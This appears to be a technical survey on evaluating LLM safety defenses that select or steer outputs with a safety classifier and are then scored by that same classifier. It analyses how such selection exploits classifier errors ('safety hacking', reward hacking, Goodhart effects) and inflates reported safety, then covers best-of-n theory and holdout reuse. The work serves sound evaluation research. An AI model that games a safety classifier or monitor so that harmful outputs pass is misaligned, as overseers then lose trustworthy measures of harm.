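# Evaluating safety defenses whose optimization target is also the evaluation metric

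## What it means for a defense to be scored by the classifier it queries

A safety classifier is a program that takes text, usually a user's request together with a language model's answer, and returns a score or verdict for how harmful the text is. Examples include Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned for this task, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a web service. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know Thy Judge* that developers rely on such classifiers both to benchmark a model before release and to guard it in live use.

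A test-time defense makes a model's outputs safer while it answers, without retraining the model. Many of these defenses query a safety classifier and choose or change the output until its score is low enough. If researchers then measure the defense with the same classifier, the improvement they report mixes a real fall in harmful output with the classifier's mistakes.

### One prompt, from request to score

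An evaluator picks a request from a benchmark, which is a fixed list of harmful requests. The request might be for a web page that imitates a bank's login screen to steal passwords. The evaluator may wrap it in a jailbreak, which is a rewording or added text meant to get past the model's safety training. A judge then marks the model's answer 1 if it delivers the harmful content and 0 if it does not. The judge can be a classifier, a general language model with grading instructions, or a person. The attack success rate is the share of requests marked 1.

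In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat this figure as an estimate of how often answers meet a true criterion. That criterion is separate from the judge's verdict and is roughly whether an expert would rule that the answer breaks the stated policy. They also warn that "attack success rate" covers several different quantities. If a prompt counts as a success whenever the judge flags any of 392 sampled answers, a prompt with a one percent chance of being flagged per sample succeeds about 98 percent of the time.

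The flag rate is the share of outputs that a given judge classifies as harmful. The harm rate is the share that are harmful by the evaluation's intended standard. Researchers usually estimate the harm rate from careful human labels.

The two rates differ because judges make mistakes in both directions. A judge's false negative rate is the share of harmful outputs, such as a working phishing page, that it passes as safe. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. For example, it might flag a polite refusal because the refusal repeats the request.

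Eiras and colleagues measured the false negative and false positive rates of four open safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful by the majority vote of three human annotators. The false negative rate was 0.02 for WildGuard, 0.04 for Llama Guard 3, 0.12 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.50 for ShieldGemma. False positive rates were between 0.10 and 0.22. The sample is small, since a rate of 0.02 is one miss among 50 harmful answers, and the rates also depend on the kind of text. When a language model rewrote the same answers as stories, the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36, although a human annotator's labels did not change. A classifier's false negative rate is therefore specific to the distribution of outputs it was measured on, and a defense changes that distribution.

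### How defenses use a classifier

A defense's guiding classifier is the classifier it queries, and its query budget is the number of times it may query that classifier for one prompt. In the simplest defense, the classifier scores the request, the answer or both, and if the score crosses a threshold, the user gets a refusal instead of, say, the phishing page they asked for. A resampling defense discards the flagged answer and has the model generate another, until one passes or the budget runs out.

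Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one that the guiding classifier scores best. *Saffron-1* (2025) defines "inference scaling" similarly, as sampling several completions and selecting the best by some scoring criterion. Practical systems often combine safety with quality. One method is to discard the answers that a safety classifier flags and return the remaining answer that a second model rates most helpful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) develops another method, which ranks answers by r − λc, where r is a learned helpfulness score, c is a learned harm score and λ is the weight given to harm.

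Guidance can also act before an answer is complete. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a probability for each candidate. Chittepu and colleagues give the general rule for token-by-token guidance as

score(next token) = log p(next token) + w · r(text so far, including that token)

where p is the unguided model's probability, r is the guiding model's score and w sets the strength of the guidance. The defense then samples in proportion to p · exp(w · r), so a continuation that starts to lay out the phishing page loses probability within the sentence. One difficulty is that some guiding models learned from complete answers and now have to score fragments.

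The last use changes the model's input and leaves the sampling alone. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjust the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. They can't get a usable gradient through the model's sampling or from the moderation service they query, so they estimate one. They add small random noise to the embeddings, generate an answer for each noisy copy, measure how much its harm score differs from the unperturbed prompt's, and average the noise directions weighted by those differences. They then move the embeddings in the opposite direction and repeat the process up to ten times. With eight noisy copies per step, a number they found sufficient, a single prompt can require about ninety queries, while blocking may need only one.

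A defense that queries the classifier more heavily probably also finds more of its mistakes. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, suspect this is true of methods that repeatedly steer generation toward good scores, but they analyze only independent samples that a classifier filters once and leave the question about steering open.

### Reported reduction, real reduction and overstatement

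An evaluator tests a defense by running the benchmark without it and then with it. The reported reduction is the fall in flag rate under the scoring judge, and the real reduction is the fall in harm rate. Overstatement is the reported reduction minus the real reduction or, where noted, the ratio of the two. The fall in flag rate can also be measured with an independent judge, which is a scoring judge that the defense never queried and that was not used to tune it.

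In a hypothetical test on 400 prompts, the guiding classifier flags 100 answers without the defense and none with it. An independent judge flags 110 and then 30, and careful human readers find 120 harmful answers and then 60. The reported reduction is 25 percentage points, the independent judge's is 20 and the real one is 15, so the report overstates the reduction by 10 points, or a factor of about 1.7. The contrast is sharper in relative terms, because the defense removed all harmful answers by the classifier's verdicts but only half by the human labels. The independent judge reveals only part of the gap because it also passes some harmful answers that the guiding classifier passed.

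One might put the overstatement down to a weak classifier, but weakness alone works in the other direction. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate in terms of the judge's errors, which in the vocabulary used here is

flag rate = (1 − false negative rate) × harm rate + false positive rate × (1 − harm rate)

If the judge's false negative and false positive rates are the same with and without the defense, the reported reduction equals the real reduction times (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate). For a judge better than chance, that factor lies between 0 and 1. With ShieldGemma's rates it is 0.4, so a real fall of 20 points would be reported as 8 points. A judge that makes errors but isn't exploited by the defense therefore understates the defense's effect.

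The classifier can overstate a defense's benefit only if its error rates change between the two runs. Chouldechova and colleagues show that such differences can matter even without optimization. In their example, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 0.5 and a judge is 80 percent accurate on both, but the expected measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge's false positive and false negative rates differ between the systems. They were concerned with comparisons across models and jailbreaks, but a defense that selects on the judge has the same problem in an extreme form. If it resamples until the classifier passes an answer, every harmful answer that reaches the user is one the classifier missed. On the delivered answers, the classifier's false negative rate is therefore 1 and its flag rate is 0, whatever the true harm rate.

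Wachi and colleagues call the selection of an answer that passes the learned safety check but violates the true criterion "safety hacking". (They count such an answer as a false positive, since "safe" is the positive verdict in their notation; here it is a false negative.)

### Degrees of overlap

The overlap is clearest when the defense and the evaluation use the same model at the same threshold. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) constrains its search with a learned cost model and a budget of 10, and defines the safety rate as the share of answers whose cost under that model is at most 10.

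A defense can also be scored by the same model it queries, but with a different threshold. Saglam and Kalogerias stop optimizing when the moderation score drops below 0.1, then count the answers that the moderation service flags at its own unpublished cut-offs. Both thresholds apply to the same underlying scores, so a harmful answer that mistakenly gets a tiny score passes both. Giving the same judge model new grading instructions is a related case. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) applied twelve versions of a grading prompt to one model and found that surface rewording alone could move the rate of harmful verdicts by up to 20.1 points. That change is large, but it gives no reason to think that the reworded judge misses different answers for different reasons.

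Two separate models may share training data or ancestry. Chittepu and colleagues trained their guiding harm model on the BeaverTails dataset. In one of their two evaluations, they scored answers to BeaverTails test prompts with a harm model from the closely related Beaver series. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable scale for how closely two models are related: they can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through fine-tuning or synthetic training text, or both can belong to one family. The paper studied judges that grade models trained on a related model's text, not defenses, and found that the bias tends to grow as the relation gets closer.

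The nearest parallel is in machine translation. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for tuning and evaluating with the same or related metrics. They call it direct when the metric is used to choose among outputs at test time and indirect when it is used in training. The effects were stronger in the direct case they tested. Selecting translations by one metric also inflated scores on other metrics correlated with it.

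Judges that share no software can still apply the same written policy. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses a Llama Guard 3 scoring prompt that lists fourteen categories of unsafe content, including violent crimes, defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse. If a guiding classifier was trained on labels that follow the same list, both it and Llama Guard 3 could miss a harm outside those categories.

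At the far end of the range, the method never consulted the judges that score it. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for instance, reports safety under five judges held out from training. Such judges are "independent" in the sense defined above, which means only that the method did not consult them. Whether their errors are independent is an empirical question.

### Overfitting to prompts and exploiting the measure

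Two different errors are called overfitting. The first is overfitting to the sample of prompts. If researchers try many thresholds, values of n or instruction texts on the same 400 prompts and keep whichever does best, they will pick some settings that suit those prompts by luck. Testing on fresh prompts from the same source reveals this error, because the gain shrinks.

The second error concerns the measuring function, and testing on new prompts does not expose it because a test-time defense runs a new search for every prompt. Given a phishing request that nobody has used before, it generates new answers, queries the same classifier, and may select a new false negative. The flag rate stays as low on new prompts as on old ones. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a similar distinction between reliability, which concerns sampling variation, and validity, which concerns systematic mismeasurement.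 A larger benchmark narrows the confidence interval around the flag rate but does not reduce the gap between the flag rate and the harm rate.

Formal guarantees can have the same limit. Chittepu and colleagues prove that their estimate of λ, the weight on harm, approaches the best value as the number of calibration prompts and the number of sampled answers per prompt both grow. This addresses the error from finite sampling, but the constraint that λ enforces is an average of the learned harm score, so errors in that score remain even when λ is perfectly calibrated.

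The two errors need separate checks. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) runs both, though on a research assistant and not a safety defense. On 100 held-out tasks, the optimized prompt raised the mean score from 0.684 to 0.767, which is evidence against overfitting to the tuning tasks. On 12 held-out tasks, the gain was 0.129 under a judge from another model family and 0.069 under the original judge, which is evidence against a gain peculiar to the original judge. The order of these checks is the right one to copy, but the results are little evidence of how a test-time defense would perform, because twelve tasks are few and this optimizer tuned a prompt in advance instead of selecting each output by its score.

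### Why querying the classifier is legitimate

Querying the classifier is still not cheating, because a deployed defense can consult it on every real request. A system that looks up a benchmark's answers, by contrast, relies on information it won't have in real use. Moderation services exist to help operators filter or block harmful output. If draws are independent, discarding flagged answers lowers the harm rate whenever the classifier flags a larger share of harmful answers than of harmless ones. This is a weak requirement, and all four judges that Eiras and colleagues tested met it.

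When a defense searches for answers that lower a classifier's score, a low flag rate from that classifier shows that the search succeeded, but it is doubtful evidence of how much harm remains. Evidence about harm has to come from another source, and systems built around classifiers can supply it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes block-and-refuse classifiers in production, measures robustness mainly by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries by human red-teamers (people who deliberately attack the system).

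## How selecting on an imperfect classifier inflates its own score

A resampling defense delivers only answers that its guiding classifier doesn't flag, but some of them are still harmful. The harmful fraction can be calculated with elementary probability from the classifier's false-positive and false-negative rates and how often the model produces harmful answers before filtering.

### Resampling until the classifier accepts

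Let p be the probability that a fresh answer to a given prompt is harmful, b the classifier's false negative rate and a its false positive rate. A draw can pass in two ways. Either it is harmful and the classifier misses it, with probability p·b, or it is harmless and the classifier rightly lets it through, with probability (1 − p)(1 − a). If the defense redraws after every flag, the harm rate among accepted answers is

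p·b / (p·b + (1 − p)(1 − a))

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general version of this for any "verifier", a program that accepts or rejects candidate answers. Drawing more candidate answers raises the chance that the verifier accepts at least one, but it doesn't change the proportion of accepted answers that are good.

Equivalently, acceptance multiplies the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), by b/(1 − a). With b = 10% and a = 5%, the multiplier is about 0.105, so a pass divides the odds of harm by about 9.5, whatever they were before.

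Suppose first that every prompt has p = 20%. The odds fall from 1:4 to 1:38, and the residual harm rate is 0.02/0.78, or 2.6%, so the defense works well. Now suppose that one prompt in five has p = 99%, perhaps because a jailbreak works on it almost every time, and that the rest have p = 0. The undefended harm rate is nearly the same, at 19.8%. But the odds on the vulnerable prompts fall only from 99:1 to about 10:1, so 91% of their accepted answers are harmful and the overall harm rate is about 18%. The guiding classifier's flag rate is 0% in both scenarios.

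Before the defense, this classifier would flag about 22% of answers in either scenario. The reported reduction is therefore about 22 percentage points in both, while the real reduction is 17.4 points when harm is spread evenly and 1.6 points when it is concentrated. The same classifier, with the same error rates, overstates the reduction by a factor of 1.3 in the first case and 14 in the second. A second judge with equal error rates, but whose errors were independent of the first's, would measure a reduction of about 1.3 points in the concentrated case and so reveal nearly all of the overstatement.

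Blocking once and refusing gives a different result. The share of prompts that end in a harmful answer is then just p·b averaged over prompts, about 2% in both scenarios, because a flagged prompt gets no second chance to produce a harmful answer that slips through. Iyengar's formula also covers budgets in between. If s is the probability that a single draw passes, and the defense refuses after n flagged draws, the share of harmful deliveries for a prompt is (p·b/s)·(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ). In the two scenarios this gives the following shares of all prompts ending in a harmful answer:

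| Query budget | Every prompt at p = 20% | One prompt in five at p = 99%, the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (block and refuse) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 16.4% |
| Unlimited | 2.6% | 18.2% |

The guiding classifier's flag rate is zero in every cell (counting refusals as unflagged), so it is no help in choosing among these budgets. Blocking refuses about 22% of prompts, some of them needlessly. Resampling refuses fewer, but the right-hand column shows up to nine times as much harm.

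Only measurement can show whether real prompts look more like the left column or the right. The best evidence in the theoretical literature comes from mathematics and coding, where answers are judged wrong rather than harmful, and success rates there vary widely from problem to problem. Iyengar reports that one Llama 3 model solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but the measured figure is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

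*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) explains that when tasks differ in difficulty, later draws are worse than early ones because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. In the paper's model, with values fitted to a small Llama 3.1 model on a coding benchmark, 42% of tasks are hard. The generator is right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. After one rejection, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 16% on the first draw to 42% on the second. When Stroebl and colleagues counted the harm of accepting a wrong answer as four times the benefit of accepting a right one, the best number of draws in their experiments was five or fewer for all four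 models they examined.

They used a benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge correctness. They note that the gaps they found "would have been invisible" if the original tests had served both purposes, as a defense's classifier does when it is also used to score the defense.

### When errors persist for a prompt

The worked example assumes that the classifier's errors on a given prompt are independent, so it has a 10% chance of missing each new harmful answer whether or not it missed the earlier ones. Real errors probably cluster. A classifier that misses a phishing page in one language is likely to miss the next page in that language too. The formula still applies, but one has to use each prompt's own a and b and then average the results, which can give a quite different answer from the worked example.

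In an extreme case, the classifier misses every harmful answer on one prompt in ten and none on the others, so its average false negative rate is still 10%. With p = 20% everywhere, the residual harm rate is 2.1% instead of 2.6%. In the concentrated scenario it drops from 18% to 2%, because on nine-tenths of the vulnerable prompts the defense keeps drawing until it gets a harmless answer, which takes about 105 draws on average. So at the same average rate, false negatives that persist on particular prompts do less damage under resampling than independent ones, which give each new harmful answer another chance of being accepted.

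Persistent false positives have the opposite effect. Suppose the classifier flags every harmless answer on one prompt in twenty, perhaps because it reacts to words in the request that any polite refusal repeats, and flags no harmless answers elsewhere. On those prompts, only harmful answers that it misses can pass. With p = 20% everywhere and fresh false negatives at 10%, the residual harm rate rises from 2.6% to 7.3%. Too much caution on a few prompts therefore causes harm, not just inconvenience, when the defense keeps searching until an answer passes.

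A classifier's published average error rates therefore do not determine how well a resampling defense built on it will perform. Iyengar found a similar problem with panels of language-model judges on a set of hard science questions. The judges' error rates varied with question difficulty, and a forecast that used one pooled rate for all questions overstated the benefit of extra judging about twofold. Error rates also depend on the model being tested. On one coding benchmark, the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests ranged from 1.5% for a weak model to 31% for GPT-4o.

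Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments of the same answer may not help either. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the achievable quality of accepted answers exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of bad answers by a larger factor than that of good ones. Voting makes the judge more likely to accept any answer, good or bad, that it already accepts more than half the time. On a mathematics benchmark, moving from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and that of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a proportionally smaller rise. On the science questions, it cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Voting has no effect when a classifier always returns the same score for the same text.

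### Scores on a continuous scale

Many guiding classifiers return a number, and best-of-n keeps the answer with the lowest one. Write the score as

score = harm + error

and suppose that, across answers to one prompt, harm and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with error averaging zero. For normal variables, the expected change in harm per unit change in score is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent of harm, that ratio is

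r = var(harm) / (var(harm) + var(error))

A fraction r of the spread in scores reflects real differences in harm. The defense has access only to the score, so any rule that selects on it achieves a real gain of r times the reported gain.

With r = 0.8 and scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, best-of-10 lowers the expected score by 1.54 and expected harm by 1.23. Best-of-100 lowers them by 2.51 and 2.01. The drop in score is 1.25 times the drop in harm in both cases, but the absolute overstatement grows from 0.31 to 0.50. In this model, more selection still always reduces expected harm.

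The relevant r is the one among answers to the same prompt, because best-of-n compares only those. A validation set that mixes easy and hard prompts will usually overstate it, because part of the classifier's measured performance comes from telling easy prompts from hard ones. In Iyengar's data on software-engineering agents, a verifier ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 79% of the time when attempts at different tasks were pooled, but 75% of the time when both attempts were at the same task.

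Now let a second judge score the selected answers. Its score is also harm plus an error, with the same error variance, and the two judges' errors have correlation c. Selecting on the first judge's score drags the second judge's error along in proportion to c, so the second judge reports this fraction of the first one's gain:

r + c(1 − r)

With r = 0.8 and c = 0.6, the fraction is 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.92. The real gain is 20% smaller than reported, but the gain measured by the second judge is only 8% smaller. In general, the second judge reveals a share 1 − c of the overstatement, which is 40% here.

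An evaluator who observes the 0.92 has to solve the formula for r, and the result is very sensitive to c. If the errors are uncorrelated, r is 0.92. If c is 0.8, r is 0.6, and if c is 0.9, r is only 0.2. Two judges can therefore agree closely whether the defense delivers nearly all of its reported gain or only a fifth of it. Evaluators have to measure the correlation separately against human labels, as a later section discusses. Random noise peculiar to the second judge averages out over many prompts, so a noisy judge with unrelated errors is more useful here than a precise one that shares the guiding classifier's errors.

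### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know this effect from choosing among investments or projects. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than the estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is the true value plus standard normal noise. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average.

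The example corresponds to best-of-3 on a prompt where the three answers are equally harmful (r = 0). The optimizer's curse weakens as the true values move further apart, and Smith and Winkler (2007) still found this pattern after correcting an error in their simulations. A safety defense therefore has the most trouble with prompts where the model's answers barely differ in harm, because the classifier will still rate one as the least harmful even if all of them are bad.

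Smith and Winkler recommend starting with a prior distribution for the true values, updating it with the estimates using Bayes' rule, and choosing by the posterior means, which do not suffer from the optimizer's curse. In the normal model above, this shrinks each score's distance from the average by the factor r. If r is the same for every answer, the same answer wins and only the estimate of how good it is changes. If the classifier is less reliable on some kinds of answer than on others, the choice can change too, because the less reliable scores are pulled harder toward the average.

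The lecture *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) objects that the method requires probability distributions that the analyst may be unable to obtain. For safety classifiers, analysts can at least estimate these distributions by having people label a sample of answers. But the sample must resemble the answers that the defense selects, which come from the extreme end of the score distribution, where ordinary validation data are scarcest.

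### Heavy-tailed error

The constant ratio r is a property of the normal distribution, and relying on it far out in the tail would be a mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens to the true quality of selected answers as the score threshold for selecting them rises without limit. It models the score as quality plus an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to that of unselected ones. If the tail of the error is lighter than that of any exponential distribution and quality has no upper bound, average quality grows without limit.

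The reason is that when the sum of two such quantities is very large, nearly always only one of them is extreme, and if the error is heavy-tailed, that one is nearly always the error. A cruder example shows the same mechanism at finite n. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a formatting quirk that gives it the best possible safety score regardless of content. Best-of-10 picks such an answer about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10%, best-of-1,000 about 63% and best-of-5,000 more than 99%. Answers with the quirk are as harmful as the average answer, so at best-of-5,000 the defense achieves almost nothing but gets a nearly perfect score.

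Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searching for token sequences with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, which is mildly reassuring. However, the models tested were general reward models, not safety classifiers, and a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed error without proving it. Kwa and colleagues mention capping the score as a protection when training a model, but this does not change which answer best-of-n selects if capping preserves the ranking.

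Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice, and they give an example where selection fails without it even though the error has light tails. Quality is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 for answers of middling quality (between −1 and 1) and zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come from middling answers with large errors, so the real gain again goes to zero. A safety classifier could behave like this if it judged clear refusals and clear compliance accurately but was erratic on evasive or partly harmful answers.

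True quality can also rise with n at first and then fall, a pattern between steady improvement and total loss. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that under best-of-n and similar methods, the expected true reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. The theorem as stated is too general, because it also requires the average true reward, as a function of the score, to turn at most once. For instance, with scores x spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a true reward of 0.361x − 0.641x² + 0.333x³, best-of-n improves up to n = 2, gets worse until n = 10 and then improves again. With the added condition, the theorem supports the paper's proposal to find the turning point on data with both the score and the true reward, and to stop there. The score used for selection cannot locate that point by itself,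 because it keeps improving on both sides of it.

### What the theorems on best-of-n establish

The models so far assume a particular shape for the error. Two recent papers analyze how badly best-of-n can do when only the size of the error on ordinary answers is known. Such theory is new. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), work on test-time scaling largely omits imperfect verifiers.

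*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers a single prompt and assumes that each answer has a true reward, which here could be 1 if the answer is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. The algorithm can use only a learned reward, whose error ε is its root-mean-square difference from the true reward on answers drawn from the unmodified model. The paper compares the algorithm with an ideal policy. The comparison depends on "coverage", C, which measures how much more likely the ideal policy is than the unmodified model to give the answers the ideal policy prefers. If the ideal policy is to give only harmless answers, C is 1/(1 − p), where p is the unmodified model's probability of giving a harmful answer. In the worked example, C is 1.25 for prompts with p = 20% and 100 for prompts with p = 99%.

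Their main bound on how far best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy is, up to constant and logarithmic factors and with rewards between 0 and 1,

shortfall ≤ C/N + √N · ε

where N is the number of draws. The first term shrinks with more draws, because a good answer is more likely to be among them. The second grows, and its origin is simple. Best-of-n can make any answer at most N times as likely as it was, and under that limit the average error on selected answers can be at most √N times the root-mean-square error on ordinary ones. The same expression therefore caps the overstatement of the guiding score. With ε = 0.1, the cap is 0.1 for a single draw, 0.4 for sixteen draws and 1.0 for a hundred, at which point it no longer rules anything out.

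This is a worst case. In the normal model the gap grows far more slowly, at roughly the square root of the logarithm of N. But Huang and colleagues prove that the worst case can occur, since for any large enough N, best-of-n loses about √N · ε on some problems. They also show that even the best choice of N can leave a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), while no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than order √C · ε. For ε = 0.01 and moderate C, these are roughly 0.046 and 0.01.

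The proposed remedy, an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. It estimates a cut-off from the sampled scores, discards answers below it, and accepts each remaining answer with a probability proportional to its margin above the cut-off. A setting β controls how strongly high scores count. When β is well chosen, the algorithm's shortfall is the smallest possible up to a constant factor, and for any fixed β its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. In experiments with 8,192 draws per question on school mathematics problems, best-of-n guided by a weak reward model lowered one language model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. The weak reward model's score kept rising throughout the range in which accuracy fell. With the strongest reward model, both methods raised accuracy by 12 to 13%, and the difference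 between them was within the margin of error.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by changing how they define success and error. (Block is an author of both papers.) They measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the unmodified model under the true reward. The error, δ, is the rate at which the learned and true rewards rank two ordinary answers differently. They argue that these definitions fit practice more closely because reward models are trained mostly on pairwise comparisons. They also point out that multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-n selects.

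Under these assumptions, the shortfall is at most about N · δ, up to a logarithmic factor, plus a term for good answers that the unmodified model gives too rarely to be found in N draws. They prove a matching lower bound for every algorithm that works by sampling and scoring. Best-of-n with a well-chosen N is therefore optimal up to that logarithmic factor, and Huang and colleagues' method can be arbitrarily worse by this measure. This is consistent with the earlier lower bound because its hard cases involve a few rare answers with very high true reward, which greatly affect an average but barely affect a win rate.

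For safety, the choice between average reward and win rate depends on how one counts harm. If an answer is either harmful or harmless, the two measures are equivalent up to a constant factor, and both papers find best-of-N close to optimal when N is well tuned. If harms differ greatly in severity, average reward seems the better target, because under a win rate, avoiding a rude remark counts the same as avoiding working instructions for a weapon. In that case, the pessimistic results of Huang and colleagues matter more.

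Large N remains dangerous on either account. Sriraman and Block's fix is to draw N answers, keep the top fraction 1/M by score, and return one of those at random. The shortfall then contains M · δ instead of N · δ, so drawing more answers does no harm. In the earlier example of a quirk that affects one answer in a thousand, choosing at random from the best tenth of 1,000 answers returns a quirky one about 1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000.

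Someone still has to choose M, β or N, and the right value depends on how large the guiding model's error is. The guiding score can't guide this choice because it is nearly always highest under the strongest selection available. Prompts on which the model almost always complies are the hardest to get right. With C = 100, the defense needs a hundred or more draws to have a good chance of finding a harmless answer, and at that many draws the cap on the error term is at least ten times the classifier's ordinary error.

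## What adaptive data analysis says about reusing a holdout

Developers usually choose the number of draws or the strength of selection by trying several settings on one set of prompts and keeping the one that scores best. Earlier scores then influence which settings they try later, so the prompt set gradually becomes less useful as a test. The field of adaptive data analysis studies how fast this happens. Its theorems bound the gap between a setting's score on those prompts and its score on new ones, however the developer chooses what to try next.

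### Statistical queries and the union bound

In the standard setup, an analyst asks for averages over an unknown distribution, and the answers are estimated from n independent samples. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) ask how many statistical queries can be answered accurately from the samples. A statistical query is a function φ that gives every possible data point a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer is the average of φ over the whole distribution.

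In a test of a safety defense, each data point is a prompt, and φ(x) is 1 if the classifier flags the defense's response to prompt x and 0 otherwise. The correct answer to the query is the flag rate over all prompts of the kind being tested. Each query here is a complete run over the prompt set, whereas a query budget counts classifier calls for a single prompt.

If the analyst fixes k queries in advance, the plain sample average works well. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that any one average is off by more than ε. Adding up these probabilities over all k queries, a step known as the union bound, gives

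probability that any of the k averages is off by more than ε ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Solving for ε gives an error on the order of √(log k / n), which grows very slowly with k. On 1,000 prompts with 95% confidence, the error is at most 4.3 percentage points for a single query, 6.4 for 100 queries and 8.0 for 10,000.

This argument fails once the analyst chooses a query after seeing earlier answers. Hoeffding's inequality needs a function chosen without regard to the sample, and the new query depends on the sample through those answers. The union bound still holds if it covers every query the analyst might have ended up asking. If each answer is a yes or a no, 100 answers can lead to 2¹⁰⁰ different final queries, and using 2¹⁰⁰ in place of k raises the bound for 1,000 prompts from 6.4 points to 19. In general, the logarithm of the number of possible queries is now proportional to k, so the error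 bound grows like √(k/n).

### A majority vote that predicts coin flips

A short example shows that the larger error can occur. An analyst has 1,000 data points whose labels are fair coin flips, so nothing can predict them. The analyst makes 100 labelings, also by coin flips, and asks for the accuracy of each one on the 1,000 points. The scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If a labeling scores below half, the analyst flips all its labels, so that 48% becomes 52%. The average accuracy of the 100 labelings is then 51.3%.

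Finally, the analyst takes a majority vote of the labelings on each point. Each vote is right with probability 0.513, independently of the others, so right votes outnumber wrong ones by 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority vote's measured accuracy on the same 1,000 points is therefore about 60%, although its accuracy on new points is 50%.

While k is well below n, the false gain is about (1/π)·√(k/n), so it grows at the same rate as the repaired union bound. Picking the best of the 100 labelings would have shown only about 54%. With 1,000 labelings, the best one shows about 55% and the vote about 79%. Combining many weak results from the same data is therefore much more dangerous than selecting one of them, even though only the last query is adaptive.

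Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use a variant of this procedure to attack machine learning competitions. Their attacker discards the poor labelings instead of flipping them, and they prove that the resulting bias is still of order √(k/n). They simulated the leaderboard rules of the competition host Kaggle, with 4,000 hidden labels and scores rounded to five decimal places, and the attack produced a strongly biased score. Coarser rounding prevents this only when the rounding step is larger than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

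Reusing a holdout can inflate results without any ill intent. In an example by Dwork and colleagues, an analyst checks whether each of d attributes has a positive or negative average in a sample of size n, then uses those signs to combine the attributes into one linear model. On pure noise, the model's apparent fit averages √(2/π)·√(d/n), while its true fit is zero. A developer follows much the same procedure when they test a hundred small changes to a defense's instructions one at a time, keep those that seemed to help, and then score the combination on the same prompts.

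### Why noisy answers help

Adding random noise to each answer makes the answers less exact but can make them more accurate about the distribution, because noise can make the analysis more stable. The survey *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that an algorithm is stable if changing one of its inputs barely changes its output, and that stable algorithms cannot overfit.

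Differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect people's records, requires that replacing any one data point hardly changes the probability of any output. Unlike many other definitions of stability, it still holds when an analyst runs several stable procedures in sequence, although the protection weakens at a known rate as the answers accumulate. Anything the analyst computes from differentially private answers, including the choice of the next query, is also differentially private, so the analyst cannot tailor a query closely to the quirks of the sample.

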